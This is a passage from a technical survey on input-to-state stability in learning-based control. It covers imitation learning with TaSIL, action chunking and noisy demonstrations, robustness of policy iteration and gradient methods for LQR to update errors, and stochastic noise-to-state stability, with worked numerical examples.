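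The constraint is hard to enforce because it requires a Lyapunov function for pairs of trajectories. In experiments on a system with ten state variables, Tu and colleagues used a penalty instead. With 250 demonstrations, the penalty reduced the median distance between the learner's and the expert's final states from 0.34 to 0.15 for the most stable expert, but only from 2.07 to 1.90 for the least stable one. They left the constraint out when training a policy for a simulated four-legged robot, so the theorem does not cover that policy.

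### Matching the expert's derivatives

Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TaSIL*, put the stability assumption on the expert alone. They first show that the learner stays within a distance r of the expert's path if

|π̂(x) − π\*(x)| ≤ γ⁻¹(r)

at every state x within r of that path. The proof goes step by step. The two trajectories start together, and as long as the learner has stayed within r, all its errors so far are at most γ⁻¹(r), so its next state is within r as well. If the expert's loop is x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) plus the action error, the gain is 5, so to stay within 0.1 of the expert the learner must match its actions to within 0.02 throughout a tube of radius 0.1. The expert's loop has to be incrementally ISS only for errors up to some limit, provided the mismatch also stays below that limit.

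Demonstrations contain states on the path but not in the rest of the tube. TaSIL (Taylor series imitation learning) therefore trains the policy to match both the expert's actions and their derivatives with respect to the state. If the derivatives agree up to order p, the mismatch at distance r from the path grows only like r^(p+1). If the gain is γ(s) = C·s^ν, the condition allows a mismatch of up to a constant times r^(1/ν), so it holds for small r if p + 1 > 1/ν.

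Matching the actions alone (p = 0) is enough when ν is above 1, because small errors then have a disproportionately small effect. With the usual linear gain, ν = 1, the learner must also match the first derivative. Otherwise the mismatch can grow in proportion to r, and the slope has to be below a threshold, just as L had to be below 0.2. If some policy in the class can match the expert exactly, the number of demonstrations needed for an imitation error of τ grows like τ^(−1/ν), ignoring logarithms. Reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many demonstrations for ν = 1 and 100 times as many for ν = ½.

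Pfrommer and colleagues tested the prediction on a system whose exponent ν they could set. As predicted, performance began to deteriorate near ν = 1 when they matched only actions, near ½ when they added first derivatives, and near ⅓ when they added second derivatives. On simulated walking robots, matching first derivatives performed nearly as well as or better than DAgger and DART, two standard methods that collect extra data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that DAgger runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the correct actions at the states it visits, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. DART adds noise to the expert's actions during the demonstrations.

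The derivatives are easy to obtain if the expert is a neural network, and one can estimate them by querying an expert at neighbouring states, but a person steering a robot arm cannot supply them. TaSIL also addresses only the shift in states caused by the learner's own errors. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) keeps TaSIL's local stability assumption and develops a version of the method that is also robust to other shifts.

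### Exponential error despite stable dynamics

Without such extra information, the learner's error can grow exponentially even if the system is stable both with no controller and under the expert. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this for systems in which the effect of any difference in state or action decays exponentially in both cases.

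The proof rests on a pair of linear systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. With one choice of their parameter, the first system is

x₁(k+1) = 1.5x₁(k) + 0.75x₂(k) + u₁(k),  x₂(k+1) = −0.75x₁(k) + u₂(k),

and the second is

x₁(k+1) = −0.875x₁(k) + 0.75x₂(k) + u₁(k),  x₂(k+1) = u₂(k).

Both systems are stable without control. In each, the expert cancels all the terms and brings the state to zero in one step. If every demonstration starts with x₁ = 0, the expert applies u₁ = −0.75x₂ and u₂ = 0 in both systems, so the data contain no information about how to respond to x₁.

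A linear policy that fits the data has u₁ = ax₁ − 0.75x₂ for some number a. Each step multiplies an error in x₁ by 1.5 + a in the first system and by a − 0.875 in the second. These factors differ by 2.375, so for any a, at least one has an absolute value of 1.1875 or more. In that system, an error of 0.001 exceeds 5 after 50 steps. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would not reproduce the expert's response to x₂.

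Simchowitz and colleagues create the initial error by adding a separate region where the expert follows a nonlinear function that n demonstrations determine only approximately. In the resulting family of problems, some algorithm achieves a training error proportional to a small number εₙ. But for every algorithm, the family contains a problem on which the error in operation is at least proportional to 1.05^T·εₙ, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200 steps.

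The result covers every algorithm that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning, if the policy it returns is smooth, responds only to the current state, and has no state-dependent randomness. If the system may be unstable without control, the factor becomes 2^T and the policy no longer has to meet these conditions.

In an experiment on such a system, the error in operation rose during training while the validation loss fell. Random actions eventually did better than all the learned policies, because their effects die out in a stable system. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have meant choosing one of the worst.

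These worst-case results depend on demonstrations that leave a direction unexplored. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that if the expert's states are spread out smoothly enough and the expert's loop is stable, the error of ordinary imitation grows at most in proportion to T, apart from a small term for the edges of the data. Knowing the dynamics would help, since one could then restrict the search to policies that stabilise the system.

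### Executing actions in chunks

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways to avoid the exponential growth. One is action chunking, which is already common in robotics. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out several of them before observing the state again.

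Suppose the system is x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k) and the learned policy is u = 0.3x. Replanning at every step multiplies the state by 1.2, so it diverges. Suppose also that the network has implicitly learned the wrong dynamics, x(k+1) = −0.5x(k) + u(k), under which its policy would be stable. From a state x, it predicts the actions 0.3x, −0.06x, 0.012x and so on. Executing a chunk of two actions before replanning multiplies the state by 1.02, a chunk of three by 0.93, and a chunk of eight by 0.55. Within each chunk, the wrongly predicted actions shrink toward zero, and the effect of the initial state also fades because the system is stable without control.

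In general, chunking makes the learned loop exponentially incrementally ISS if the chunks are long enough, and the required length grows only logarithmically with the system's constants. The error in operation is then at most a constant times the training error, however long the task. This result assumes that the system is incrementally stable without feedback, that the policies have bounded slope, and that the learned policy is stable under the dynamics it implicitly predicts. Zhang and colleagues list the last assumption as a limitation because ordinary training does not enforce it.

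The experiments agree with the theory both where its main assumption, that the system is stable, holds and where it fails. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, while predicting longer chunks without executing them in full had little lasting effect. The robot's actions are target positions, and a fast low-level controller that tracks them makes the system stable. HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, has no such controller, and chunking made its performance far worse.

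Whether robots satisfy the stability assumption is less clear. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) added a small error to a single action in twelve simulated manipulation tasks and measured how the resulting deviation changed over the next 8 to 24 steps. Most measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify as growth or decay. Among the rest, growth was more common, and replanning at every step rarely turned it into clear decay. In demonstrations of moving a can, for example, the median growth rate was 0.009 per step, or about 24% over 24 steps.

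This weakens the case for assuming that deviations decay rapidly everywhere, but it does not refute incremental ISS, which allows a deviation to grow by a constant factor before it shrinks. Goyal found that most of the growth came early, so extrapolating from short measurements overestimates growth over longer periods.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

When the system is unstable without feedback, the data have to be collected differently. The other method Zhang and colleagues analyse adds random noise to the expert's actions as the robot executes them, but records the actions the expert intended. The data then show how the expert recovers from small deviations. In the pair of linear systems above, noise on u₁ would move x₁ away from zero, and the expert's next action would reveal which system it was.

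The noise enters through the actuators, as the learner's errors do, so it spreads the states in the directions those errors will push them. Directions that the actuators can hardly affect need little coverage. For smooth dynamics and policies, and an expert whose loop is exponentially incrementally ISS, the squared error in operation is at most proportional to T/σ² times the squared training error, where σ is the noise level. Smoothness limits how large σ can be.

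Recording the noisy actions as if the expert had chosen them ruined performance on HalfCheetah at σ = 1. The theorem also assumes that half of the demonstrations are free of noise. If all of them are noisy, then on some problems no algorithm can reduce the squared error below a level proportional to σ⁴, because the noise shifts the average path of a nonlinear system. When the expert's own actions were recorded and half of the demonstrations were noise-free, one round of data collection performed about as well as DAgger and DART, which adapt their data to the learned policy.

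### Imitating a predictive controller

Model predictive control (MPC) optimises a predicted trajectory over the next several steps, applies the first action and repeats the calculation. This can be too slow for a fast machine, so engineers train a network to imitate the controller. The network's approximation error again acts as an actuator disturbance. Schoellig and colleagues list two ways to satisfy the constraints despite this error: designing the original controller with a robustness margin, or projecting the network's output onto the permitted actions.

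Unlike a human expert, an MPC expert can be evaluated by a computer at any state. One can then check the tube condition from TaSIL by measuring the error at sample states and using a slope limit to bound it between them, as in branch-and-bound. If the error is at most 0.01 at points 0.01 apart on a line, and the difference between network and controller changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the error is at most 0.01 + 2·0.005 = 0.02 everywhere on the line. This is just small enough for the earlier example with gain 5 and a tube of radius 0.1. The check doesn't work for an MPC law that jumps between actions, because there is then no finite slope limit.

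### A separate term for each error

Some machines repeat one task, such as a robot arm that follows the same path on every workpiece. After each trial, the controller uses the recorded errors to adjust its commands for the next. *Input-to-State Stability Certification via Projection Residuals for Koopman Learning Control* (Wu, Cao and Cao, 2026) proves ISS for this process. The state E(k) is the list of tracking errors over the whole of trial k, so the result concerns learning from trial to trial and does not show that the machine is stable within a trial.

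Their bound has the same form as the scalar example,

|E(k)| ≤ λ|E(k−1)| + w̄,

with λ below 1, so the error ends up within w̄/(1 − λ). The useful part is how they build w̄, the total error budget. It has separate terms for the model's prediction error, for the part of a requested correction that the actuators cannot deliver, for uncertainty about how commands affect the output, and for inexact resets between trials. Further terms cover changes in conditions after calibration, numerical error and a declared allowance for disturbances. If the final bound is too large, the designer can see which term is responsible.

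The budget assumes that the error stays within a radius R, so the procedure also checks that λR plus all the other terms is at most R. It rejected one candidate controller because this total was 1.07R.

An accurate predictor can also fail the test, because the model must reliably give the direction in which a change of command moves the output. In one example, the weakest effect of a command in the learned model was 0.010, with an uncertainty of 0.025, so the true effect could have been zero or in the opposite direction. The procedure rejected this model. However, its prediction error was also much larger than that of the accepted models (0.118 compared with at most 0.020), so the example does not show that an accurate predictor would be rejected for this reason alone.

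The table shows how the budget and the final bound changed in simulations of a nonlinear oscillator, with λ about 0.47.

| Quantity varied | Level | Budget w̄ | Final bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | 0.005 | 0.091 | 0.172 |
| Disturbance | 0.090 | 0.286 | 0.540 |
| Measurement noise | 0 | 0.114 | 0.216 |
| Measurement noise | 0.10 | 0.248 | 0.469 |
| Model mismatch | 0 | 0.114 | 0.215 |
| Model mismatch | 0.22 | 0.335 | 0.631 |

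Most of these increases come from allowances the designer enters. When the mismatch rose from 0 to 0.22, the allowances also rose by 0.22, while the measured prediction error rose only from 0.004 to 0.005. The sweep therefore illustrates the formula more than it tests it. The main simulation run is a better test. Its error fell below the certified bound of 0.178 after 4 trials and then never exceeded 0.110.

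Wu and colleagues estimate the prediction error term from a finite number of calibration runs. They fix the controller, record the largest prediction error in each run and take a high percentile of these values. If later runs are statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs, the chance that a new run's largest error exceeds this value is at most a chosen risk. They used 120,000 simulated runs and a risk of 4%, but far fewer runs would be possible on a real machine. At a 4% risk, the method needs at least 24 runs, and with exactly 24 it has to use the largest error observed. This part of the guarantee no longer holds if the task, the actuator limits, the reset procedure or the pattern of disturbances changes after calibration.

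## Gradient and evaluation errors during learning

One can apply ISS to the training of a controller, as Wu and colleagues do to a series of trials, by treating the parameters as the state and the error in each update as the disturbance. Pang and Jiang (2021) stress in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* that robustness to these errors differs from the finished controller's robustness to disturbances in the plant.

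Most of the results concern the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), because its exact solution is known and one can measure how far the trained controller is from it.

### A training problem with one parameter

Take the system x' = u from x(0) = 1, with the controller u = −Kx and the cost ∫(x² + u²)dt. The state is e^(−Kt), so for K > 0 the cost and its gradient are

J(K) = (K² + 1)/(2K),  ∇J(K) = (K² − 1)/(2K²) = ½(1 − 1/K²).

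The best gain is K = 1, with cost 1. *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* (Sontag, 2025) uses this example, as does the paper on gradient descent by Cui and colleagues.

If K is zero or negative, the state does not converge and the cost is infinite, so training has to stay inside the set of stabilising gains. Ordinary distance from the optimum is a poor measure of progress. For example, K = 0.01 is only 0.99 from the optimum, yet the loop is almost unstable. Sontag (2021), in *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows*, replaces distance with a size function, a continuous function that is zero only at the optimum and grows without limit as the parameters go to infinity or approach the edge of the set. The cost gap J(K) − 1 is a size function, and at K = 0.01 it is 49. If the cost gap stays below a finite bound throughout training, every controller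 produced is stabilising.

### Small-disturbance ISS

Let z be the parameters, V a size function and z(k+1) = f(z(k), w(k)) the training process. The process is small-disturbance ISS if there are a number d > 0, a class KL function β and an increasing function γ with γ(0) = 0 such that

V(z(k)) ≤ β(V(z(0)), k) + γ(max|w|)

for every starting point in the set and every disturbance with max|w| < d. The gain γ only has to exist below d, and it may go to infinity as the disturbance approaches d. If d is infinite, the property is ordinary ISS.

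The matching Lyapunov condition is that, for some class K function ρ and class K-infinity function α,

|w| ≤ ρ(V(z)) implies V(f(z, w)) − V(z) ≤ −α(V(z)).

Here ρ is the disturbance that training can withstand at a given distance from the optimum. ISS requires ρ to grow without limit as this distance increases, but under small-disturbance ISS it may level off, and the level it approaches can be taken as d. Cui, Jiang and Sontag (2024) proved in *Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stability of Perturbed Gradient Flows* that such a V exists exactly when a continuous-time process is small-disturbance ISS, and Cui and colleagues later proved the same for discrete time. To construct V, they write the disturbance as w = d·v/(d + |v|), where v can have any size. Every v gives a w smaller than d, so the process with v as its input is ISS in the ordinary sense, and the known converse theorem for ISS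 supplies a V.

Local ISS also limits the disturbance, but it limits the starting point too. Cui and colleagues show the difference with the system

x(k+1) = x(k) − 2x(k)/(1 + x(k)²) + w(k).

Without a disturbance, ln(1 + x²) falls at every step, so the system is globally asymptotically stable and therefore locally ISS. But the pull towards zero is at most 1 and shrinks like 2/x for large x. A constant disturbance of 0.1 drives every state above 20 to infinity, and one of 0.01 does the same above 200. No disturbance bound d > 0 works for all starting points, so the system is not small-disturbance ISS.

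### Inexact policy iteration

Policy iteration alternates between computing the current controller's cost from every state and choosing the best action assuming this cost describes the future. For the one-parameter problem, the cost from state x is Px² with P = (K² + 1)/(2K), and the improved gain is P. Starting from K = 10, successive gains are 5.05, 2.62, 1.50, 1.08 and 1.003.

If the evaluation is wrong by w, the update becomes

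K(i+1) = (K(i)² + 1)/(2K(i)) + w(i).

A constant error of 0.1 leads to K = 1.105 and a cost of 1.005. The fraction is never less than 1, so the next gain is positive whenever w is above −1, however far the current gain is from the optimum. An error of −1 at K = 1 makes the next gain 0, so the loop is no longer stable.

Pang, Bian and Jiang (2020), in *Robust Policy Iteration for Continuous-time Linear Quadratic Regulation*, analysed the general problem in continuous time, and Pang and Jiang did so in discrete time. In both cases the state of the training process is the matrix P that describes the cost of the current controller, and the optimum is P\*. For any σ < 1, there is a ball of some radius δ around P\* in which an exact iteration multiplies the distance to P\* by at most σ. A small evaluation error w adds at most a constant c times its size, so

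|P(i+1) − P\*| ≤ σ|P(i) − P\*| + c·max|w|.

The iteration is locally ISS because, if c·max|w| is less than (1 − σ)δ, it never leaves the ball and ends up within c·max|w|/(1 − σ) of the optimum.

For a distant starting gain, the proof uses the fact that exact policy iteration from any stabilising gain enters the ball after finitely many steps. Each step depends continuously on the error, so the iteration still enters the ball if the errors are small enough. How small they have to be depends on the starting gain and the accuracy wanted. Pang and Jiang describe the result as small-disturbance ISS, but the definition above requires a single d for all starting gains, and their theorem doesn't provide one. In the one-parameter problem, such a d exists and equals 1.

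The evaluation error often comes from an estimated model. *The Role of Identification in Data-driven Policy Iteration* (2024) gives an ISS-type bound for policy iteration that runs while the model is still being estimated, with the estimation error as the disturbance. *Convergence and Robustness of Value and Policy Iteration* (2024) gives a similar bound for value iteration, which updates the estimated cost without fully evaluating each controller. This bound has separate coefficients for errors in the model matrices A and B, so one can see which error matters more.

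Pang and Jiang also tested an algorithm that needs no model. It runs the plant once under a starting controller with random exploration added, then reuses these data to evaluate every later controller by least squares. The test system had three state variables, two controls and random disturbances. For each setting, they did 100 runs of five policy iterations. As the number of data points rose from 200 to a million, the fraction of runs in which every controller stabilised the system rose to one, and the average excess cost fell towards zero. More computation per evaluation lowered the excess cost but hardly affected stability.

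Pang and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor under a weak and a strong disturbance, starting from one gain near the optimum and one far from it. All gains were stabilising. The final error grew with the disturbance, but not noticeably with the starting gain's distance from the optimum. However, both test systems are stable without control, so these experiments don't show how the methods cope with a plant that can become unstable when a bad update provides too little control.

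### A constant error in the gradient

Gradient methods change the parameters gradually instead of jumping to an improved controller. With very small steps, training on the one-parameter problem follows

K' = −(∇J(K) + e),

where e is the error in the gradient. Under a constant error, K settles where ∇J(K) = −e, which gives K = 1/√(1 + 2e).

| Gradient error e | Final gain K | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
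| 4 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.3 | 1.58 | 1.107 |
| −0.45 | 3.16 | 1.74 |
| −0.49 | 7.07 | 3.61 |
| −0.5 or less | grows forever | grows forever |

Positive errors push K towards zero, where the gradient grows without bound and can therefore balance them. When errors are negative, K moves upwards, where the gradient never exceeds ½ and so cannot balance errors larger than that. Training is therefore small-disturbance input-to-state stable (ISS) but not ISS, and the bound d on the size of the errors cannot be above ½.

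With an actuator disturbance d, the physical loop is x' = −Kx + d, and its gain is 1/K. At K = 3.16 the gain is 0.32, compared with 1 for the optimal controller, so the training error has raised the cost but made the loop less sensitive to this disturbance. If e is below −0.5, training diverges, although every controller it produces gives an ISS loop.

An error of 0.5 is easier to reach than it may seem. When there is no model, one can estimate the gradient by trying pairs of controllers on either side of the current one, as *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) does. In the one-parameter problem the estimate is

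(J(K + r) − J(K − r))/(2r).

If r is 0.1 and each measured cost can be off by 0.05, the gradient can be off by 0.5. At K = 100 the cost is about 50, so a measurement error of 0.1% can cancel the gradient. A larger r reduces this effect, but the difference then approximates the slope less accurately, and K − r must stay positive to keep the trial controller stable.

### How fast the gradient grows

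In general, let z' = −(∇J(z) + e), and let V be the gap between J(z) and the lowest possible cost. Then

V' = −|∇J|² − ∇J·e ≤ −½|∇J|² + ½|e|²,

so the cost falls wherever the gradient is larger than the error. What matters is how small the gradient can be at a given cost gap. Suppose that

|∇J(z)| ≥ α(V(z))

for all parameters z. If V is a size function, the shape of α decides which property training has:

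| α, as the cost gap grows | Example cost | Its gradient | Training is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| increases without limit | z⁴/4 | z³ | ISS |
| increases but levels off | (K² + 1)/(2K) | ½(1 − 1/K²) | small-disturbance ISS |
| is positive but may fall back to zero | ln(1 + z²) | 2z/(1 + z²) | integral ISS |

Gradient descent on the last cost function, ln(1 + x²), with a step size of 1 is the system described earlier that Cui and colleagues use to show that local and small-disturbance ISS differ. Real training runs take discrete steps, and in discrete time integral ISS means only that descent with exact gradients converges.

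The classical condition on α is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, α(r) = √(λr) for some λ > 0. It makes the cost gap shrink at least as fast as e^(−λt) and doesn't require J to be convex. The one-parameter cost violates the inequality for large K, where the gap falls at a constant rate of about ¼ per unit of time. The gap starts to shrink exponentially only near the optimum.

This difference led to an error in 2021, when Sontag stated that the LQR gradient is bounded below by a function that grows without limit, which would make training ISS. Cui and colleagues corrected this in 2024 with the counterexample x' = x + u, for which the gradient tends to ½ as the cost goes to infinity. They then proved that for every continuous-time LQR problem with positive definite cost weights, α can be a class K function, so the gradient flow is small-disturbance ISS. Earlier estimates had covered only bounded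 sets of gains, which is enough for integral ISS but gives no single d that works for every such set.

Discrete-time LQR does satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. Sontag explains why by sampling the one-parameter system every h units of time. The loop becomes x(t+h) = (1 − hK)x(t), which is stable only for K between 0 and 2/h, and the cost is approximately

(1 + K²)/(K(2 − hK)).

Now a gain that is too large destabilises the loop, so the cost and its gradient go to infinity at both ends of the interval. With h = 0.1, an error of −0.6 holds K at about 2.7 instead of sending it to infinity as before. However, the constant λ tends to zero as h does, so the guarantee becomes useless when sampling is very fast.

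Logistic regression, a standard method for classifying data, also has a gradient that levels off. Cui, Jiang and Sontag (2025) prove this in *Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems* for data that no linear rule can separate perfectly, under a rank condition. The simplest case has one weight z and two identical data points with opposite labels. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)) + ln(1 + e^z). Its gradient, tanh(z/2), stays below 1, so a constant error of 1 or more drives the weight to infinity.

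### Finite steps

Real training takes steps of a finite size η:

z(k+1) = z(k) − η(k)·(∇J(z(k)) + e(k)).

The cost rises to infinity at the edge of the stabilising set, which pushes a continuous flow back, but a finite step can jump over the edge. In the one-parameter problem, even an exact gradient step with step size 6 moves K from 1.73 to −0.27.

Cui and colleagues prove that gradient descent is small-disturbance ISS if α is of class K and η(k) stays above some positive minimum and at or below 1/L. L bounds how fast the gradient changes over all parameters whose cost is no higher than the current one. The upper limit on η can be very small. For example, K = 10 has the same cost as K = 0.1, where the gradient changes at a rate of 1/K³ = 1,000, so the first step size from K = 10 can be at most 0.001. Even if η is always set to its permitted maximum, which grows as the cost falls, bringing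 K from 10 to 1.1 takes about 5,100 steps.

Their proof also shows that if the error stays below half the level that α approaches, the cost gap ends up at or below about α⁻¹(2·max|e|). In the one-parameter problem, this bound covers errors up to 0.25, half of what training can withstand. For errors up to 0.2, it guarantees a final cost gap of 0.34, about ten times the 0.033 that the worst constant error produces. The bound is this loose because the proof uses half of α to ensure that the cost falls at a definite rate.

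Small errors can also stop a method that chooses its step size by trial. Sontag gives the example of minimising x²/2 on the interval from −1 to 1. If the state is 0.1 and the gradient error is −0.2, the estimated gradient is −0.1 instead of 0.1, so the method steps away from the minimum. Every such step increases x²/2, and a step size of 9 or more takes the state out of the interval. A method that searches for the best step size therefore stays at 0.1. This does little harm here because the method can stall only within 0.2 of the minimum.

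Two other methods correct the slow progress of plain gradient descent at large gains. The natural gradient rescales the gradient by a matrix that depends on how quickly the current loop settles. In the one-parameter problem, the rescaled gradient is K − 1/K, which keeps growing with K. Cui and colleagues permit a step size of 0.047 from K = 10, and at that size the method takes just over 60 steps to reach K = 1.1. The Gauss–Newton method moves towards the gain that policy iteration would produce next. With η = 1 it is policy iteration, but Cui and colleagues' theorem requires η to be at most ¼. For these shorter steps, the theorem gives a single d for all stabilising starts, which Pang and Jiang's theorem for full steps does not.

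### The cart-pole test

Cui and colleagues tested all three methods on a linear model of a cart that balances a pole, with four gains to learn. Training started from a stabilising controller and used a step size of 0.01. The error in each component of the update was a sum of 100 sine waves with random frequencies, multiplied by a noise level.

At noise level 1, all three methods approached the optimal gains and stayed close to them. Plain gradient descent needed about 15,000 iterations, compared with about 500 for the natural gradient and Gauss–Newton methods. At noise level 20, all three stopped early because an update produced a controller that no longer stabilised the cart-pole.

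The noise level multiplies a sum of 100 sine waves whose typical size is about 7, so the noise added an error of about 0.07 to each gain at every update at level 1, and about 1.4 at level 20. The same noise level differs in severity across the three methods because each adds the noise to a different search direction. Since sine waves largely cancel over time, the test is milder than a constant error of the same size, which the theorem also covers. The results agree with small-disturbance ISS, but they cover only two noise levels on one system, so they show only that the limit for this kind of noise lies somewhere between those levels.

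### Beyond a single matrix of gains

The theorems all assume that the starting controller is stabilising. For a plant that is stable without control, zero gain is enough. For an unstable plant with unknown dynamics, finding a stabilising controller is a separate learning problem, and the cost cannot be used to guide the search because it is infinite until such a controller is found. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* addresses this problem and bounds the error of its gradient estimates.

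Neural networks bring a further difficulty. Sontag studies the simplest case, a network without nonlinear units, in which the gain is a product of weights. For x' = u with K = k₁k₂, the chain rule gives a squared gradient of

|∇J(K)|²·(k₁² + k₂²) ≥ (K² − 1)²/(2K³),

because k₁² + k₂² is at least 2K. The right-hand side is larger than the cost gap, (K − 1)²/(2K), for every K other than 1, so the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality holds with λ = 1. Splitting one parameter into two has removed the limit on the gradient. In the continuous flow, the cost gap now ends up at or below the square of the largest error, however large that error is. If errors push both weights upwards at a rate of 0.6, for example, K settles at about 2.2 from equal starting weights.

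This gain in robustness depends on where the error enters. If the error is in the measured slope ∇J(K), the chain rule multiplies it by the weights as well, and K again grows forever once the error reaches −0.5. For plants that are stable without control, training can also stall at a new point, where both weights are zero. Sontag therefore requires the starting weights to lie away from the path that leads there. Training is faster when the two weights differ more in size at the start, and simulations with larger weight matrices show the same pattern.

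No comparable theorem exists for deep reinforcement learning. All three rows of the table above require the gradient to be nonzero everywhere except at the global optimum. The cost of a network with nonlinear units can have other points where the gradient vanishes, and at those points α would have to be zero even though the cost gap is positive. Near such a point, even a tiny error can change the direction of training. A bound might still hold in a region around a good solution, but proving it would require showing that training starts in that region and that the errors are too small to push it out. Cui and colleagues leave policy optimisation for general Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, to future work.

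## Random noise and noise without a known bound

The bounds so far use only the maximum size of the disturbance. But sensor noise and the sampling error in a gradient estimate are random, and engineers usually model them as Gaussian. A Gaussian variable has no maximum, so the term γ(max|w|) is infinite and the ISS bound does not limit the state.

When the noise is Gaussian, no fixed bound on the state holds over unlimited time. Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues consider the system x(k+1) = f(x(k)) + w(k) with independent Gaussian noise w(k) in *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023). Suppose that, without noise, f keeps every state that starts in the region |x| ≤ B inside it. At each step there is a fixed chance ε that |w| exceeds 2B, which is enough to push the state out from anywhere in the region. The chance of staying inside for K steps is therefore at most (1 − ε)^K, which tends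 to zero as K grows. Any guarantee must be weaker, such as a bound on an average or a probability over a limited period.

### How rare the worst case is

For bounded random noise, the ISS bound is correct, but the state may practically never get near it. In the earlier system x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + w(k), disturbances of up to 0.1 can hold the state at 1. If each w(k) is instead drawn independently and uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, its variance is 0.1²/3 = 0.0033. Each step multiplies the variance of x by 0.81 and adds 0.0033, so the long-run variance is 0.0033/0.19 = 0.0175. The standard deviation is then about 0.13, and the state is within 0.26 of equilibrium about 95% of the time.

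Moving x from 0 to 0.9 takes at least 22 steps, even if every push is at full strength in the same direction. At any given step, the chance that |x| exceeds 0.9 is below 10⁻²⁴. If the loop had run at 100 steps per second since the Big Bang, the chance that |x| had ever exceeded 0.9 would be less than 1 in 10,000.

The two figures differ so much because worst-case pushes add up directly, while for independent pushes only the variances add. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on sum to 10, but the square root of the sum of their squares is 2.3. The difference is larger in slower loops. With 0.999 in place of 0.9, the two numbers are 1,000 and 22.

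### Decrease on average

Schoellig and colleagues define two stochastic properties for independent noise with mean zero. A loop is mean-square bounded if the average of |x(k)|² over all possible runs stays finite in the long run. It is robustly asymptotically stable in expectation if

E|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + γ(s²),

where E denotes the average over runs and s² is the total variance of the noise (the trace of its covariance matrix). This is the ISS bound with a variance in place of the largest disturbance. In the example it holds with β(r, k) = 0.9^k·r and γ(s²) = 2.3s.

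The matching Lyapunov condition asks V to decrease on average, apart from a constant c that the noise may add at each step:

E[V(x(k+1)) | x(k)] − V(x(k)) ≤ −ℓ(x(k)) + c.

Here ℓ is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. To get a long-run bound, average both sides over all runs and add up the first N steps. On the left, everything cancels except the last V and the first. Since V is never negative,

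(1/N)·Σ E ℓ(x(k)) ≤ c + V(x(0))/N.

The last term fades, so the long-run average of ℓ is at most c. In the example, V = x² gives E[V(x(k+1)) | x(k)] = 0.81x(k)² + 0.0033, so ℓ = 0.19x² and c = 0.0033. The long-run average of x² is then at most 0.0175, which is exact. If ℓ ≥ aV for some a between 0 and 1, there is also a bound for each step,

E V(x(k)) ≤ (1 − a)^k·V(x(0)) + c/a.

Schoellig and colleagues state that the condition implies both stability properties for any positive definite ℓ, but ℓ must also exceed c when |x| is large. The random walk x(k+1) = x(k) + w(k) satisfies the condition with V = x², ℓ = min(x², 1) and c = 1 + s², yet its variance grows without bound. Requiring ℓ ≥ aV and V ≥ |x|² makes the claim true.

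The function V can often come from an existing ISS certificate. Culbertson and colleagues show that if the noise is added to the next state and has mean zero, a convex V that proves exponential ISS also decreases on average, with c = λs²/2, where λ bounds the second derivatives of V. This gives a much tighter bound than averaging the deterministic inequality. In the example, an earlier certificate was V(k+1) ≤ 0.9V(k) + 10w(k)², and averaging it bounds the root-mean-square state only by 0.58, over four times the true value. This bound is loose because the deterministic proof allows for a disturbance that always has the same sign as the state, whereas for independent noise the product x·w averages to zero.

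The condition is also necessary for discrete-time systems under mild regularity conditions. Teel, Hespanha and Subbaraman prove in *A converse Lyapunov theorem for asymptotic stability in probability* that if such a system is globally asymptotically stable in probability, then some V decreases in expected value.

### Noise of unknown strength

In continuous time, the standard model of noise is Brownian motion B(t), a continuous random path whose increments are independent and normally distributed. The system becomes

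dx = f(x)dt + g(x)S(t)dB,

where the matrix S(t) sets the strength of the noise and SSᵀ is its covariance. As Mateos-Núñez and Cortés (2015) point out in *pth moment noise-to-state stability of stochastic differential equations with persistent noise*, such noise is not a legitimate input for ISS, because the accumulated length of a Brownian path is infinite over any interval.

Deng, Krstić and Williams (2001), in *Stabilization of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Driven by Noise of Unknown Covariance*, therefore bound the state by the largest covariance instead of the largest noise value. In its usual form, noise-to-state stability requires that for every ε between 0 and 1 there are functions β and γ such that, at each time t,

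|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(max|SSᵀ|) with probability at least 1 − ε.

The Lyapunov condition is LV ≤ −α(V) + γ(|SSᵀ|), with α of class K-infinity, where LV is the expected rate of change of V:

LV = ∇V·f + ½·tr(Sᵀgᵀ∇²V g S).

The second term appears because noise raises a curved function on average. Equal pushes of +h and −h leave the average of x unchanged but add h² to the average of x². (If α only levels off, the bound may hold only for small covariances. Cui and colleagues use this weaker version for gradient training with random errors.)

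A controller can have this property without any knowledge of how strong the noise is. Take dx = u·dt + s·x·dB with s unknown. Under u = −kx, the average of x² changes at the rate (s² − 2k) times itself, so for any fixed k it grows once s² exceeds 2k. Under u = −kx − x³,

LV = −2kx² − 2x⁴ + s²x² ≤ −2kx² + s⁴/8

for V = x², and the average of x² ends up at or below s⁴/(16k) for every s.

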